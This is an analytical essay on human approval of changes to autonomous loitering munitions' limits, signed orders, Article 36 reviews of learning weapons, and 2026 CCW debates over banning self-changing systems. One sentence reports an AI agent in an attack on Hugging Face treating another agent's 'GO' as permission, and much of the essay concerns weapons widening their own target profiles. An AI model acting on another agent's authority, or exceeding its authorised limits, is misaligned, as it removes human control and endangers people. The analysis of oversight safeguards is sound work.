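Suppose 80 minutes into the 90-minute search, the ten munitions have found no radar, and the system sends a request to search for another 15 minutes. The person who answers must have authority over that limit. The commander set it, so she can extend it, or a deputy can if she gave him that power before launch. If her headquarters had set the limit because friendly troops would enter the square afterwards, only headquarters could extend it. The operator at the console may abort a strike without asking anyone, but can't add a target or extend the search. The commander can't approve a use that the weapon's legal review ruled out.

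Besides the question "Extend search?", the screen needs to show her the old and new limits side by side, the age of the latest pictures of the area, any friendly or civilian movements expected in the extra 15 minutes, and an estimate of the added risk. If all ten munitions are still flying, they will have about 33 more encounters with civilian look-alikes in those 15 minutes. If errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong strike is 1 − 0.998³³, or about 6%.

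Her approval should also expire quickly. A truck travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers two kilometres in three minutes, so a picture that was accurate when she looked at it may soon be wrong.

The munitions must be able to check that the answer came from her. Engineers usually do this with a digital signature. Her equipment uses a secret key to compute a code from the message, and the munition checks the code with a matching public key. The check fails if anyone has altered the message, and an enemy who captures a munition gets only the public key, which can't sign orders. But an enemy can record a genuine order and transmit it again. If the order says only "extend by 15 minutes", six repeats would add another hour and a half, if the fuel lasted. Each order should therefore name the mission and the munitions, state the new finishing time, and carry a serial number that the munitions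 accept only once.

The run-time monitor should check the signature and store the new limit, so that the software requesting a change can't also grant it. In the attack on Hugging Face, an AI agent treated another agent's "GO" as permission. A signature requirement would have prevented that if no agent could use the key. If a headquarters lets its planning software sign orders, a valid signature no longer shows that a person approved them.

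Investigators will need a record of the decision. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a chain of records showing who authorised an engagement and under which legal instrument, along with an interlock that blocks engagements outside the mission plan. The interlock resembles a run-time monitor and would probably have the same limitations. The records would be more useful if they also preserved what the commander saw, because a name and a time don't show whether her approval was reasonable. The ground station should keep a copy, since the munition's log will probably not survive the strike.

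### If no answer comes

The commander may not answer a request for approval, either because they are busy or because the enemy is jamming the link. The system must not treat silence as consent, because an enemy could then widen the attack by jamming. It can stop, continue under the old limits, or switch to a mode that the commander approved before launch.

The right choice depends on why the system sent the request. If the request is for more time or another type of target, the old limits are still sound and the munitions can keep to them. In the example, they would search for the remaining ten minutes and then end their flight. But if the system sent the request because something the commander relied on is no longer true, such as when an ambulance has parked beside the radar or a munition's camera has failed, the munition should hold fire. The old limits might still permit the strike, but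 she didn't assess it in those circumstances.

Stopping the whole mission is usually safest for people on the ground, but it again lets an enemy protect his radars with a jammer.

A mode approved in advance can avoid this. The commander might decide before launch that if a camera fails and nobody answers within a minute, the munition may attack only in the northern half of the square, where her staff have found no civilian transmitters. The munition can then continue without further approval, but only if the problem is one she foresaw.

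### Approval in name only

An approval can have a valid signature and a complete record even if the commander made no real decision. One reason is that she may have too little time. If she needs two minutes to check the map and the pictures, and the request arrives 30 seconds before the search ends, she can only guess. Designers can often prevent this by having the system send its request earlier. For example, it could send the request at the 80th minute, when it is clear that the munitions may need more time.

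She may also have no acceptable alternative to approving the change. If refusing would bring ten armed munitions down on the nearest village, she will approve almost anything. The same can happen if her superiors demand a written explanation for every refusal but none for an approval. Planners therefore need to find a safe place for the munitions to end their flight before they ask her to choose.

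The operator may also lack information. A display that reads "Target match: 94%" doesn't show what is next to the target or whether anyone has tested the seeker in snow.

An officer who approves every request may be careless, or the requests may all have been sound. Trainers can find out which by adding to an exercise some requests that a careful officer would refuse. If there are ten of these, an officer who decided by tossing a coin would refuse them all only about once in a thousand exercises. An officer who approves all ten provides no check on the system. The trainers should put these requests late in the exercise, because automation bias tends to grow after a long run of sound requests.

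### Article 36 and the changed weapon

When engineers change the weapon itself, the state has to decide whether the earlier legal review still covers it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Reviewers assess the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse. They can clear it, reject it, or clear it with conditions.

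Article 36 binds the protocol's more than 170 parties. But Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to carry out the reviews it requires. The United States and Israel review weapons without being parties, although the United States says it does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law.

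Buchan argues that all states have a narrower duty to review weapons before fielding them, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for IHL. The argument relies on a very general phrase, but it is hard to see how a state could ensure that its forces use a weapon lawfully if nobody has checked whether they can. A state that buys a weapon also has to review it itself rather than rely on the seller's assurances.

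The conditions that reviewers attach can be more useful to a commander than a yes or no. Buchan imagines a driverless vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. Reviewers could clear it and give commanders a checklist for its use. Such conditions would also limit what the commander could approve while the ten munitions were in flight. If the reviewers cleared the munitions only against radars, she couldn't add missile launchers as targets, however good her pictures were.

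Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but doesn't define when a modified weapon becomes new. Buchan thinks it becomes new when the change is material. On his view, software that defends a state's own computer networks needs another review if engineers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone doesn't need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. The same change could matter for a loitering munition, though. If the fuel saving let it search for 120 minutes instead of 90, and commanders used the extra time, the chance of a wrong strike in the radar example would rise from 33% to 41%.

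Australia's official guide takes a broader approach, extending the legal review of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including their time in service. Buchan rejects the view that Article 36 requires continuous review. The disagreement is probably smaller in practice than it sounds, because although someone has to keep checking a learning weapon for material changes, engineers can do that and call in lawyers when they find one.

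States disagreed about the threshold in Geneva too. In early September 2026, the draft called for reviews of modifications that had a "substantial impact" on a weapon's targeting functions or anticipated effects. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the word "substantial" so that minor changes wouldn't automatically require a review. New Zealand objected that a review might be needed just to determine whether the impact was substantial. Russia wanted to delete the provision because it thought the idea of a legal review already covered it.

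The United States also suggested deleting it, or replacing it with a test of legal consequences. Under that test, a modification would need review if it could make a lawful weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or substantially change the circumstances in which its use was lawful. This answers much of New Zealand's objection, because engineers would only have to recognise that a change might have legal consequences before sending it to the lawyers, not prove that it did.

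Legal reviews were only a recommendation in the December 2025 draft, and Acheson reports that a few participants in the January consultation thought they should be an obligation. By the closing session in September, the paragraph on reviews used "must", according to Türkiye's statement in the UN transcript. Türkiye, which isn't a party to the protocol, accepted the paragraph on the understanding that each state would review weapons in line with its own obligations. The report is non-binding, so the duty of the protocol's parties to review weapons still comes from Article 36.

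Reviews also take time that troops at the front may not have. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published at the US military academy in November 2025, explains that American soldiers invalidate a weapon's legal opinion if they substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. A central office must then review the weapon again. The article argues, citing the war in Ukraine, that one office "cannot possibly keep pace" with such changes. Reviewers could avoid some of these repeat reviews by approving a range of changes beforehand. They might, for example, let units store any radar frequency within a band that testers have already checked.

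### What a reviewer needs when the weapon learns

Reviewers have to understand how engineers trained and tested the weapon, even if they aren't engineers themselves. Buchan warns that, without a sound technical explanation, a system's good record at distinguishing combatants from civilians may be "more luck than judgement". In his view, the technical experts must satisfy the reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure. If the experts can't, the reviewers may have to confine the system to defence or to stable surroundings, or require direct human control. If such limits are impossible or inadequate, the reviewers may have to reject it.

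A weapon that keeps learning in service is harder to review because its behaviour may stop matching its test results. Reviewers need to know which parts of the system can change, what data will change them, and how much they could change before the next review. They also need test results for that whole range of possible behaviour, and a reliable way to restore the approved version.

Many lawyers and engineers favour repeating the review at intervals after the weapon enters service. But Article 36 is supposed to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, and reviewers in June might only discover what a weapon had learned, and done, in May. Periodic reviews can still be preventive if each one covers the weapon's present behaviour and everything it could reasonably learn before the next.

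The seeker described earlier accepts signals within 20 megahertz of a stored frequency, which can drift by up to one megahertz per match. If testers have checked signals up to 30 megahertz either side of the original frequency, the review covers the first ten matches. After that, the seeker could accept untested signals. The state should therefore schedule the next review by counting matches, since ten could take a year in a quiet region but only a day in a busy one.

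Some learning needs no new review because it only improves how the weapon performs its task. A munition might learn to dive more steeply because it then hits more radars. If the steeper dive is no more dangerous to people nearby, the earlier legal assessment still holds. But a learning system that measures only hits won't detect an increase in that danger, so the designer has to measure it separately or limit the angle of the dive.

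### How retraining can void the test count

Suppose the munitions' seeker passed its test with no errors in 1,497 encounters with civilian transmitters. The enemy then retunes its radars, and engineers retrain the seeker to recognise the new signal. Retraining adjusts many of the numbers inside the model at once, so it can also change how the seeker responds to unrelated signals.

The new version might wrongly accept one civilian signal in 100. The test report would still show no errors in 1,497 encounters, but that result would be for a seeker that the munitions no longer carry.

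Engineers can play the old recordings to the new version, which takes little effort and may expose a serious fault. But a clean result is weaker evidence than it was the first time, because the developers may have used some of those recordings in retraining, or tried several versions and submitted the one that passed. If they tried 14 versions that each had an error rate of one in 500, and therefore a 5% chance of passing, and the errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one would pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or 51%. Recordings also can't show how a munition's own movements would change the signals it receives.

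Some test results still apply after an update. If engineers fix a fault in the radio and leave the seeker alone, the seeker's bench results remain valid. They can confirm that the seeker's software file is the same by computing a digital fingerprint, a short code that will almost certainly differ if anyone has altered the file. They would still have to test the whole munition, because the new radio software might delay the seeker or interfere with it.

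### Freezing, bounding or reviewing each update

The simplest way to keep the evidence valid is to freeze the software after approval. This prevents the weapon from learning anything dangerous, but also from adapting, so an enemy who retunes their radars may escape it. A frozen seeker can also become less safe as new models of civilian transmitter go on sale in the region.

Designers could instead let the weapon learn within fixed bounds. One way is to keep the approved seeker on board and add a second component that learns but can only veto the seeker's attacks. Whatever this component learns, the munition can't attack anything the approved seeker would have rejected, so for any given set of encounters, the rate of wrong attacks can't rise. But the munition still can't learn to recognise a retuned radar, which may have been the main reason to let it learn.

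A looser bound would allow some of that adaptation. Reviewers might let the stored frequency move by up to five megahertz in either direction. The seeker would still accept a band 40 megahertz wide at any one time, but that band could lie anywhere within a 50-megahertz range, so testers would have to check all of it. This is manageable for one number but much harder for a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, because testers can't tell from the limits on each number which signals the network will accept.

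Reviewing each update gives engineers the most freedom to improve the weapon, but it requires a lot of testing. On the earlier assumptions, repeating the original test would take about 75 trial flights for each new version, or 900 flights a year if updates were monthly. If ten reusable drones each learned from their own missions, the state would have to test ten different versions, which would take nearly 15,000 error-free encounters for each round of updates.

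For a munition that flies once for 90 minutes, learning in flight seems to offer too little to justify these difficulties. Engineers could instead collect its recordings, retrain the seeker at a base, and load the new version only after testing and approval. The argument is stronger for a drone that flies for days beyond radio contact, but that drone would also have longer to learn something harmful before anyone could check.

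### An assurance case

A reviewer who receives thousands of pages of test results still has to work out what they show. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries often organise such material as an assurance case, which consists of a claim, an argument for it, and the evidence for each step of the argument.

Suppose the designers of the munitions use the veto arrangement and claim that, after approval, the system cannot widen its target profile, meaning that it cannot attack any signal the approved seeker would reject. A very short case for this claim might look like this.

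| Step in the argument | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The munition dives only if the approved seeker accepts the signal | A mathematical proof about the code that makes this check | Another part of the software that can also order a dive |
| Nothing can change the approved seeker in flight | Failed attempts to overwrite its memory on a test bench | A fault in the memory chip's write protection |
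| The munition loads only software that an authorised person has signed | Trials with unsigned, altered and outdated versions | A stolen signing key |

The last column matters because the people who write the case usually want the weapon approved. An independent reviewer should look for weaknesses they omitted. For example, the case leaves out the radio receiver. If heat shifts the receiver's calibration by three megahertz, the stored profile stays the same, but the munition starts accepting real signals it previously rejected. The designers would have to add a step about calibration or narrow their claim.

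The case also doesn't show that the approved seeker is accurate. A seeker that mistakes every weather radar for a military one could still satisfy this claim. The designers need a separate claim about the error rate, and that claim would depend on the 1,497 encounters.

Assurance cases are particularly useful when something changes, because reviewers can see which evidence the change affects. If engineers retrain the approved seeker, the proof about the dive command may still hold, but they must repeat the error tests. A stolen signing key doesn't affect the error tests, but it means the munitions could load unapproved software.

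### What other states can check

All of this evidence normally belongs to the state that owns the weapon. Buchan notes that states tend to conduct legal reviews in secret and often classify the results, for legitimate national security reasons. This leaves other governments unsure whether the reviews are rigorous, or happen at all.

States have been most willing to share their procedures. France has recommended that states exchange information on national reviews and define best practices together. Australia has published its guide and convened expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons in Sydney in 2023 and 2024 and in Geneva in March 2025. The September draft encouraged such exchanges but kept them voluntary, with exceptions for national security and commercial secrets, which the United Arab Emirates considered very important. These exchanges can help a state that has never reviewed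 a learning weapon, but they don't show that another state followed its own procedure for a particular weapon.

Logs could provide more specific evidence. After a disputed strike, a state might show investigators the munition's log, including who had approved its target profile. If the state had already deposited a digital fingerprint of each day's log with a neutral organisation, investigators could use it to check that the log hadn't been rewritten after the strike. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the log's contents, and it wouldn't prove that the original log was accurate or complete.

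States have not agreed to anything so intrusive. Türkiye joined the consensus in September on the understanding that the report doesn't require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. India proposed tracing and record-keeping throughout a weapon's life to stop weapons from reaching terrorists and other armed groups, but records of who owns a weapon would not show who changed its target profile.

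A state could also demonstrate its weapon to foreign observers. It might fly a munition past a transmitter that doesn't fit the approved profile to show that it doesn't attack. This would be more convincing if the observers chose the transmitter and the flight path. But the host would probably refuse to let them look for weaknesses, since they could use what they found in a war. A few flights also can't rule out rare errors.

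Incident investigations examine what a weapon did in combat, but the state that used it usually holds the best evidence. The September draft said that states must have effective internal mechanisms to investigate possible violations of IHL. It would not have given other states access to the results. Russia called this requirement an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and wanted to remove the paragraph. The United States said the paragraph presented a good practice as a legal obligation. Pakistan replied that the word "internal" left each state free to design its own mechanism, and that customary law already required states to investigate credible allegations of serious violations.

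Software makes all these checks less reliable because its owner can replace it after the inspectors leave. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a launcher, and changing either takes time and may leave visible traces. Two munitions can look identical even if only one needs fresh approval to add a target.

Inspectors could record a fingerprint of the approved software and check it again later without seeing the code. If a state had secretly altered the software in 50 of its 1,000 munitions, inspectors who checked 20 at random would have about a 64% chance of finding at least one altered munition. They would need trusted hardware to compute the fingerprint, since altered software could report the approved fingerprint instead of its own. Even if all 20 passed, the state could load different software into all 1,000 after the inspection.

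Comparing fingerprints would also not cover the mission parameters. Commanders have to change the area, time and target profile for each mission, so a munition would normally store them in a separate file. An inspector who found that this file had changed couldn't tell from the fingerprint whether a commander had moved the search area by a kilometre or the system had added a new type of target.

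## Whether self-changing systems should be a separate prohibited category

Several governments have proposed banning weapons that can alter their own limits. If states had no such weapons, inspectors would not have to work out who had altered a mission file. No treaty bans these weapons as a class, and the proposals differ over which weapons the class would include.

A ban would forbid states from developing, holding or using a weapon that can change its own task or rules of engagement. A design requirement would allow autonomous weapons as long as each one needs new approval before it widens its task or limits. States could also add no new rule and judge each attack under existing IHL.

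The ban and the requirement differ mainly in what a state must do about a weapon that fails the test. If engineers discovered that the ten loitering munitions could extend their own search time, the state could correct the software and keep them under the requirement. Under a ban, it would be in breach just by possessing them, and might have to destroy them.

### The French definition and the two tiers

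In a 2016 paper for the CCW, France initially defined lethal autonomous weapons as having no human supervision and no link to the military chain of command. A munition without a radio might have fitted that description even if it never departed from its orders.

In an April 2021 opinion on autonomy in lethal weapon systems, France's defence ethics committee, which advises the armed forces minister, defined a fully autonomous weapon as one whose programming lets it change its own operating rules, particularly those on engaging targets, beyond a set framework of use. The weapon would also compute decisions and act on them without any assessment of the situation by military command.

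The committee advised France to renounce such weapons. It argued that they would break the chain of command and offer no assurance of compliance with IHL. It said they would also conflict with military ethics and with the constitutional principle that the state must be free to decide how to use its armed forces. But it thought research into autonomy should continue, partly so that France could defend itself against an enemy who used these weapons.

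A weapon has to meet both parts of this definition, so the category is narrow. Munitions that give themselves another 15 minutes have changed an operating rule, but their commander assessed the situation before launch, so the definition covers them only if that earlier assessment doesn't count. Munitions that only choose among radars within their profile belong to a different category, which the committee thought France could use under human control.

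In 2022 France, Germany, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden submitted a two-tier proposal to the expert group. States would outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons. That wording includes nothing about changes to a task or to engagement rules. A munition that extends its search but still obeys a recall order is still partly under human control, so it would probably belong with the regulated weapons.

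The two-tier structure has lasted. On 3 September 2026, Switzerland said it would judge the draft report partly by whether it kept "clear prohibitions of certain systems and effective regulations of others", according to that day's United Nations transcript. States still have to agree on which systems to prohibit.

### China's criterion of "evolution"

China proposed a different test in a 2018 position paper, which listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. The weapon has a lethal payload, nobody intervenes while it carries out its task, nobody can stop it once it has started, and its effects are indiscriminate. The fifth characteristic, which China called "evolution", is that the device learns from its surroundings and expands its functions and capabilities beyond human expectations.

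In 2022 China used the same list to describe "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it thought states could ban. A weapon must have all five characteristics to qualify. This makes evolution almost redundant as a criterion, because Article 51(4) of Additional Protocol I already forbids attacks with a weapon whose effects are indiscriminate, whether or not it learns. A designer could also take a weapon out of the category by adding an off switch.

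If the ten munitions learned on their own to attack missile launchers and bridges, they would have evolved in just the way China describes. But its ban would not cover them if the commander could still recall them. China could support such a ban without giving up any weapon an army is likely to want.

The reference to human expectations is more promising, because it resembles the criterion of what the commander assessed. But China's definition doesn't specify whose expectations count. Engineers may expect a seeker to learn new frequencies when the commander who launches it doesn't know it can.

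### From a recommended measure to paragraph 36(d)

The December 2025 draft by the expert group, the GGE on LAWS, contained several prohibitions, but none of them mentioned a system that changes its own limits. The draft covered such changes in a list of measures that states "should" take, which included ensuring that mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention".

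Another paragraph required states to take the prohibitions, requirements and measures into account when designing, developing and using these weapons. This brought the clause closer to a design requirement because engineers would have had to consider it, although a state could still have built the weapon afterward.

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a further rolling text of 5 June and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September. By September the clause required a person to execute or authorise the change, and the chair had replaced "substantially" with "material". Human Rights Watch, in its statement of 1 September, treated the clause as one component of human control, alongside the ability to deactivate the weapon. It also wanted a stronger list of prohibitions, but the addition it asked for was a ban on weapons that target people.

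Delegations disagreed about whether the measures in this list were compulsory. According to a United Nations transcript from early September, the ICRC said every autonomous weapon needed all of them, even if the details varied, and that nobody should present them as optional. Canada, speaking next, did not believe they were existing or cumulative obligations. Bangladesh worried that phrases such as "can limit" and "taking into account" would make essential safeguards optional.

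On 3 September the chair also removed a paragraph on manufacturing and acquiring weapons that cannot comply with IHL. He explained that some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and several others regretted the removal. The December version of the paragraph did not mention changes a system makes to itself. But a ban on a category of weapon needs a rule on manufacture and acquisition, because a rule on use alone doesn't stop a state from building and storing the weapon.

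The clause apparently became paragraph 36(d) of the report the group adopted on the night of 4 September. The chair had presented it as 37(d) the day before, but Türkiye called it 36(d) when it put its understanding of the clause on record. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye also listed paragraphs that used the word "must", and paragraph 36 was not among them. This suggests the clause was still a recommended measure, although Türkiye said its list was not exhaustive.

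Delegates went back to the text that evening, after Türkiye had spoken, so its statement doesn't settle the final wording. Human Rights Watch's list of what the report lost omits the clause but includes the references to design and development. So even if the clause survived intact, it no longer has the same connection to the engineer's work.

The table applies the four formulations to three versions of the ten munitions.

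| What the munitions do | French committee's definition | Seven-state proposal | China's five characteristics | Mission-parameters clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 15 minutes to their search, but obey a recall order | Arguable | Not in the banned tier | Not covered | Covered if the change is material |
| Teach themselves to attack launchers, and nobody can recall them | Probably covered | Probably in the banned tier | Covered only if their effects are also indiscriminate | Covered |
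| Attack any military equipment in the region, as ordered | Not covered | Probably not in the banned tier | Not covered | Not covered |

### The case for treating these systems separately

If the munitions add missile launchers to their targets after launch, nobody has judged whether the expected civilian harm from the new attacks would be excessive. Supporters of a ban can argue that the commander's legal assessment no longer covers those attacks.

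Singapore's delegate reminded the experts that IHL concerns what people anticipate and doesn't require perfect prediction. An opponent of the ban might add that a commander who knows her munitions adapt can include this in her forecast. She can if the engineers have told her that the munitions may add only launchers to their targets, but then she has assessed the change in advance and it isn't self-made. If the munitions may add anything, she knows only that they will change and can't estimate the harm. The argument therefore supports a ban on weapons that can widen their range of targets without a known limit. For other self-changing weapons, it supports only a requirement for approval.

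Much the same is true of the argument that a self-made change makes earlier tests and reviews inapplicable. Suppose the munitions can add any combination of six target types to their profile. There are 2⁶, or 64, possible profiles, and testing each one to the earlier standard would take 64 × 1,497, or 95,808, error-free encounters. But if adding a type never changes how the seeker recognises the others, the widest profile accepts every object that a narrower one would. If testers show that the widest profile wrongly accepts fewer than one civilian object in 500, they have shown it for all 64.

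This shortcut works only if someone can specify the widest profile. If the seeker can learn types that nobody has listed, testers cannot test the widest profile, and legal reviewers are assessing a weapon that can still change.

The French committee's point about the chain of command concerns responsibility. A commander is liable for her subordinates' crimes if she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine doesn't transfer neatly to munitions, because a munition can't commit a crime. The commander's own decision to launch matters more. If she launched the munitions near a town knowing that they could rewrite their target profile, prosecutors could examine that decision.

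Prosecutors would have more difficulty if the manufacturer had concealed the ability, or if several officers had each understood part of it, because none of them might have had the intent or knowledge that many war crimes require. The chair, Robert in den Bosch, described this concern in a Reuters report that the Indian outlet ThePrint carried in March 2026. He said some want new rules to close supposed gaps in accountability, because IHL places obligations on states and individuals, not machines.

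The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, regardless of how a weapon came to act as it did. The difficulty of blaming an individual is a good reason to require a record of who approved each change, but it supports a ban only on weapons that make changes nobody could trace to a person's decision.

The remaining argument is that a system's change to its own task can be wrong even when the resulting strike is lawful. Suppose a munition sent to attack radars finds none and instead destroys a missile launcher in an empty field. The launcher is a military objective, the strike harms no civilians, and the commander is pleased. But her headquarters may have forbidden attacks on launchers during ceasefire talks. Or the enemy may use the same launchers for nuclear missiles and might mistake the strike for the start of a nuclear attack. The munition's target profile left out launchers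 without recording why. Israel's proposal to rule out only changes that violate IHL would have allowed this strike.

Many armies train officers to depart from a plan when circumstances change and still pursue the commander's aim. But an officer knows something about that aim, can consider what her superiors would want, and has to answer to them afterwards. The argument is about authority, so it no longer applies once a person with authority has approved the attack. The objection that no machine should ever choose whom to kill is much broader, and applies equally to a munition that never changes its limits.

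### Objections to a ban

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is sufficient. They are partly right, because launching munitions that could add any target to their list would almost certainly be an indiscriminate attack if civilians were nearby. However, the rules on attacks don't stop a state from building and keeping such a munition, and they don't forbid the strike on the launcher in the empty field.

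A separate ban would have a precedent. In 1995 the CCW's parties adopted a protocol against laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently, although the older rule against unnecessary suffering arguably covered them already. No army had yet used such lasers widely. China has cited that protocol as a model for autonomous weapons.

Another objection is that no armed force wants a weapon that ignores its orders, so a ban would restrain nobody and might make other autonomous weapons look acceptable. But some might want one. An army whose communication links are constantly jammed has good reason to let a munition look for another target, and its engineers might add this ability through a series of small updates.

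The worry that a separate ban would make other weapons look acceptable is more serious. Under the earlier French and Chinese definitions, a weapon had to escape human control to count as a lethal autonomous weapon, so the ten munitions would have been outside the discussion. The characterisation that the experts agreed in September includes them, so states could now ban self-changing systems and still regulate the rest. The risk would return if they agreed on the ban and then gave up on the regulation.

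Critics can also object that the word "material" makes the line vague, but commanders already have to apply vaguer terms, including "excessive". Engineers could use a more exact test by asking whether any software on the weapon can alter the stored limits or the target recogniser without a signed order from a person. A reviewer could check this in the design. The test would need an exception for changes that only remove options, such as shortening the search. It would also miss a language model at headquarters that sets the limits too widely before launch, if headquarters lets the model sign orders.

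Compliance with a ban on self-changing systems would be as hard to verify as any other claim about a weapon's software. But the protocol on blinding lasers has no inspectors, and its parties rely on one another's officials to refuse to develop, buy or export the weapons. That can work when a weapon offers little advantage, but it is less reliable when the advantage is large.

Opponents can't easily combine this objection with the claim that nobody wants these weapons, because states seldom cheat to obtain weapons they don't want. But a state might come to want self-changing systems during a war, and it could then add the ability with a software update, whereas it would have to build blinding lasers.

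A ban would also prevent some useful adaptation. Suppose the commander's square contains ten enemy radars, and the crews retune four of them while the munitions are on their way. With a fixed profile, the munitions can hit at most six. If they accepted a wider band of frequencies, they might find all ten. But if the wider band also raised the number of civilian look-alikes from 20 to 40, the chance of at least one wrong strike would rise from 33% to 55%, assuming the same error rate and independent errors.

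A commander might accept that risk over open country but not near a port. She can approve the wider band before launch, or during the flight if the link works. She loses the benefit only if she didn't foresee the retuning and the enemy has jammed the link. An armed unmanned submarine that is out of contact for weeks would lose more, because its commander has to foresee much more. A ban that exempted narrowing would preserve some useful adaptation, since a weapon could still learn to reject objects it had previously mistaken for targets.

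### Whether a requirement would be enough

Most of these arguments favour a design requirement, which would apply to every autonomous weapon and let a state correct any fault it discovered. A ban makes more sense for a weapon designed to find new kinds of target, or set new goals, without any known limit. Nobody could test or review such a weapon properly, and correcting its software would remove its main purpose.

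A ban based on the makers' purpose would be easy to evade, because a state could describe the same software as a navigation aid with extra functions. A ban could avoid this problem by focusing on what a weapon can change, much as the experts' characterisation focuses on what a system can do. It would also cover weapons with accidental software faults, so states would need time to correct the faults before they counted as violations.

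### Who wants a ban, a requirement or neither

France, Germany and their partners have come closest to proposing such a ban, but their joint wording covers only systems completely outside human control. On 3 September, France was willing to accept the draft report as it stood. Its delegate reminded the others that the report wasn't a treaty and that later work could refine it.

China has also proposed a ban, but only on a very narrow class of weapons. On 3 September it told the experts that the draft still didn't address some of its concerns, according to the United Nations transcript. It had already objected that the mission-parameters clause might imply constant human control. The following week it supported continuing to develop rules within the convention. China might therefore accept a ban on weapons that have all five characteristics it lists, while resisting a requirement for ordinary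 autonomous weapons.

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that keeps the experts' detailed control measures, but it has not proposed a separate category for self-changing systems. In September it described a layered approach in which states would ban the systems that are hardest to control and restrict all others. It also recommends banning unpredictable weapons, which would probably cover a weapon that could widen its range of targets without limit.

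The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots has long called for bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on those that people cannot meaningfully control. Most self-changing systems would come under the second ban, so the coalition has little need for a narrower category. In August Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states, 66 of them parties to the convention, that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text. Yeni Şafak reported that the coalition called the mandate states agreed in November "watered-down".

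Pakistan has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons since 2013. In September it focused on controls for all such weapons, including predictability and traceability, and did not press for a separate category. On 3 September its delegate said that Pakistan would seek a compromise package and that there would be much more to negotiate after the session.

The United States wants neither a ban nor an international requirement, as it showed when it objected to the mission-parameters clause and to duplicate prohibitions. But the engagement limits in its Directive 3000.09 already hold American engineers to something close to the design requirement.

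Russia also wants neither. According to the United Nations transcript, it told the preparatory meeting for the review conference that human control was important but that states should decide its specific forms and methods for themselves. Türkiye, which also opposes a binding instrument, accepted the September text as a "technical reference".

The conference's president said the new talks would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under IHL and which they can only regulate. The expert group works by consensus, so supporters of a separate ban would have to persuade Russia, Türkiye and the United States to back it, or at least not to block it.
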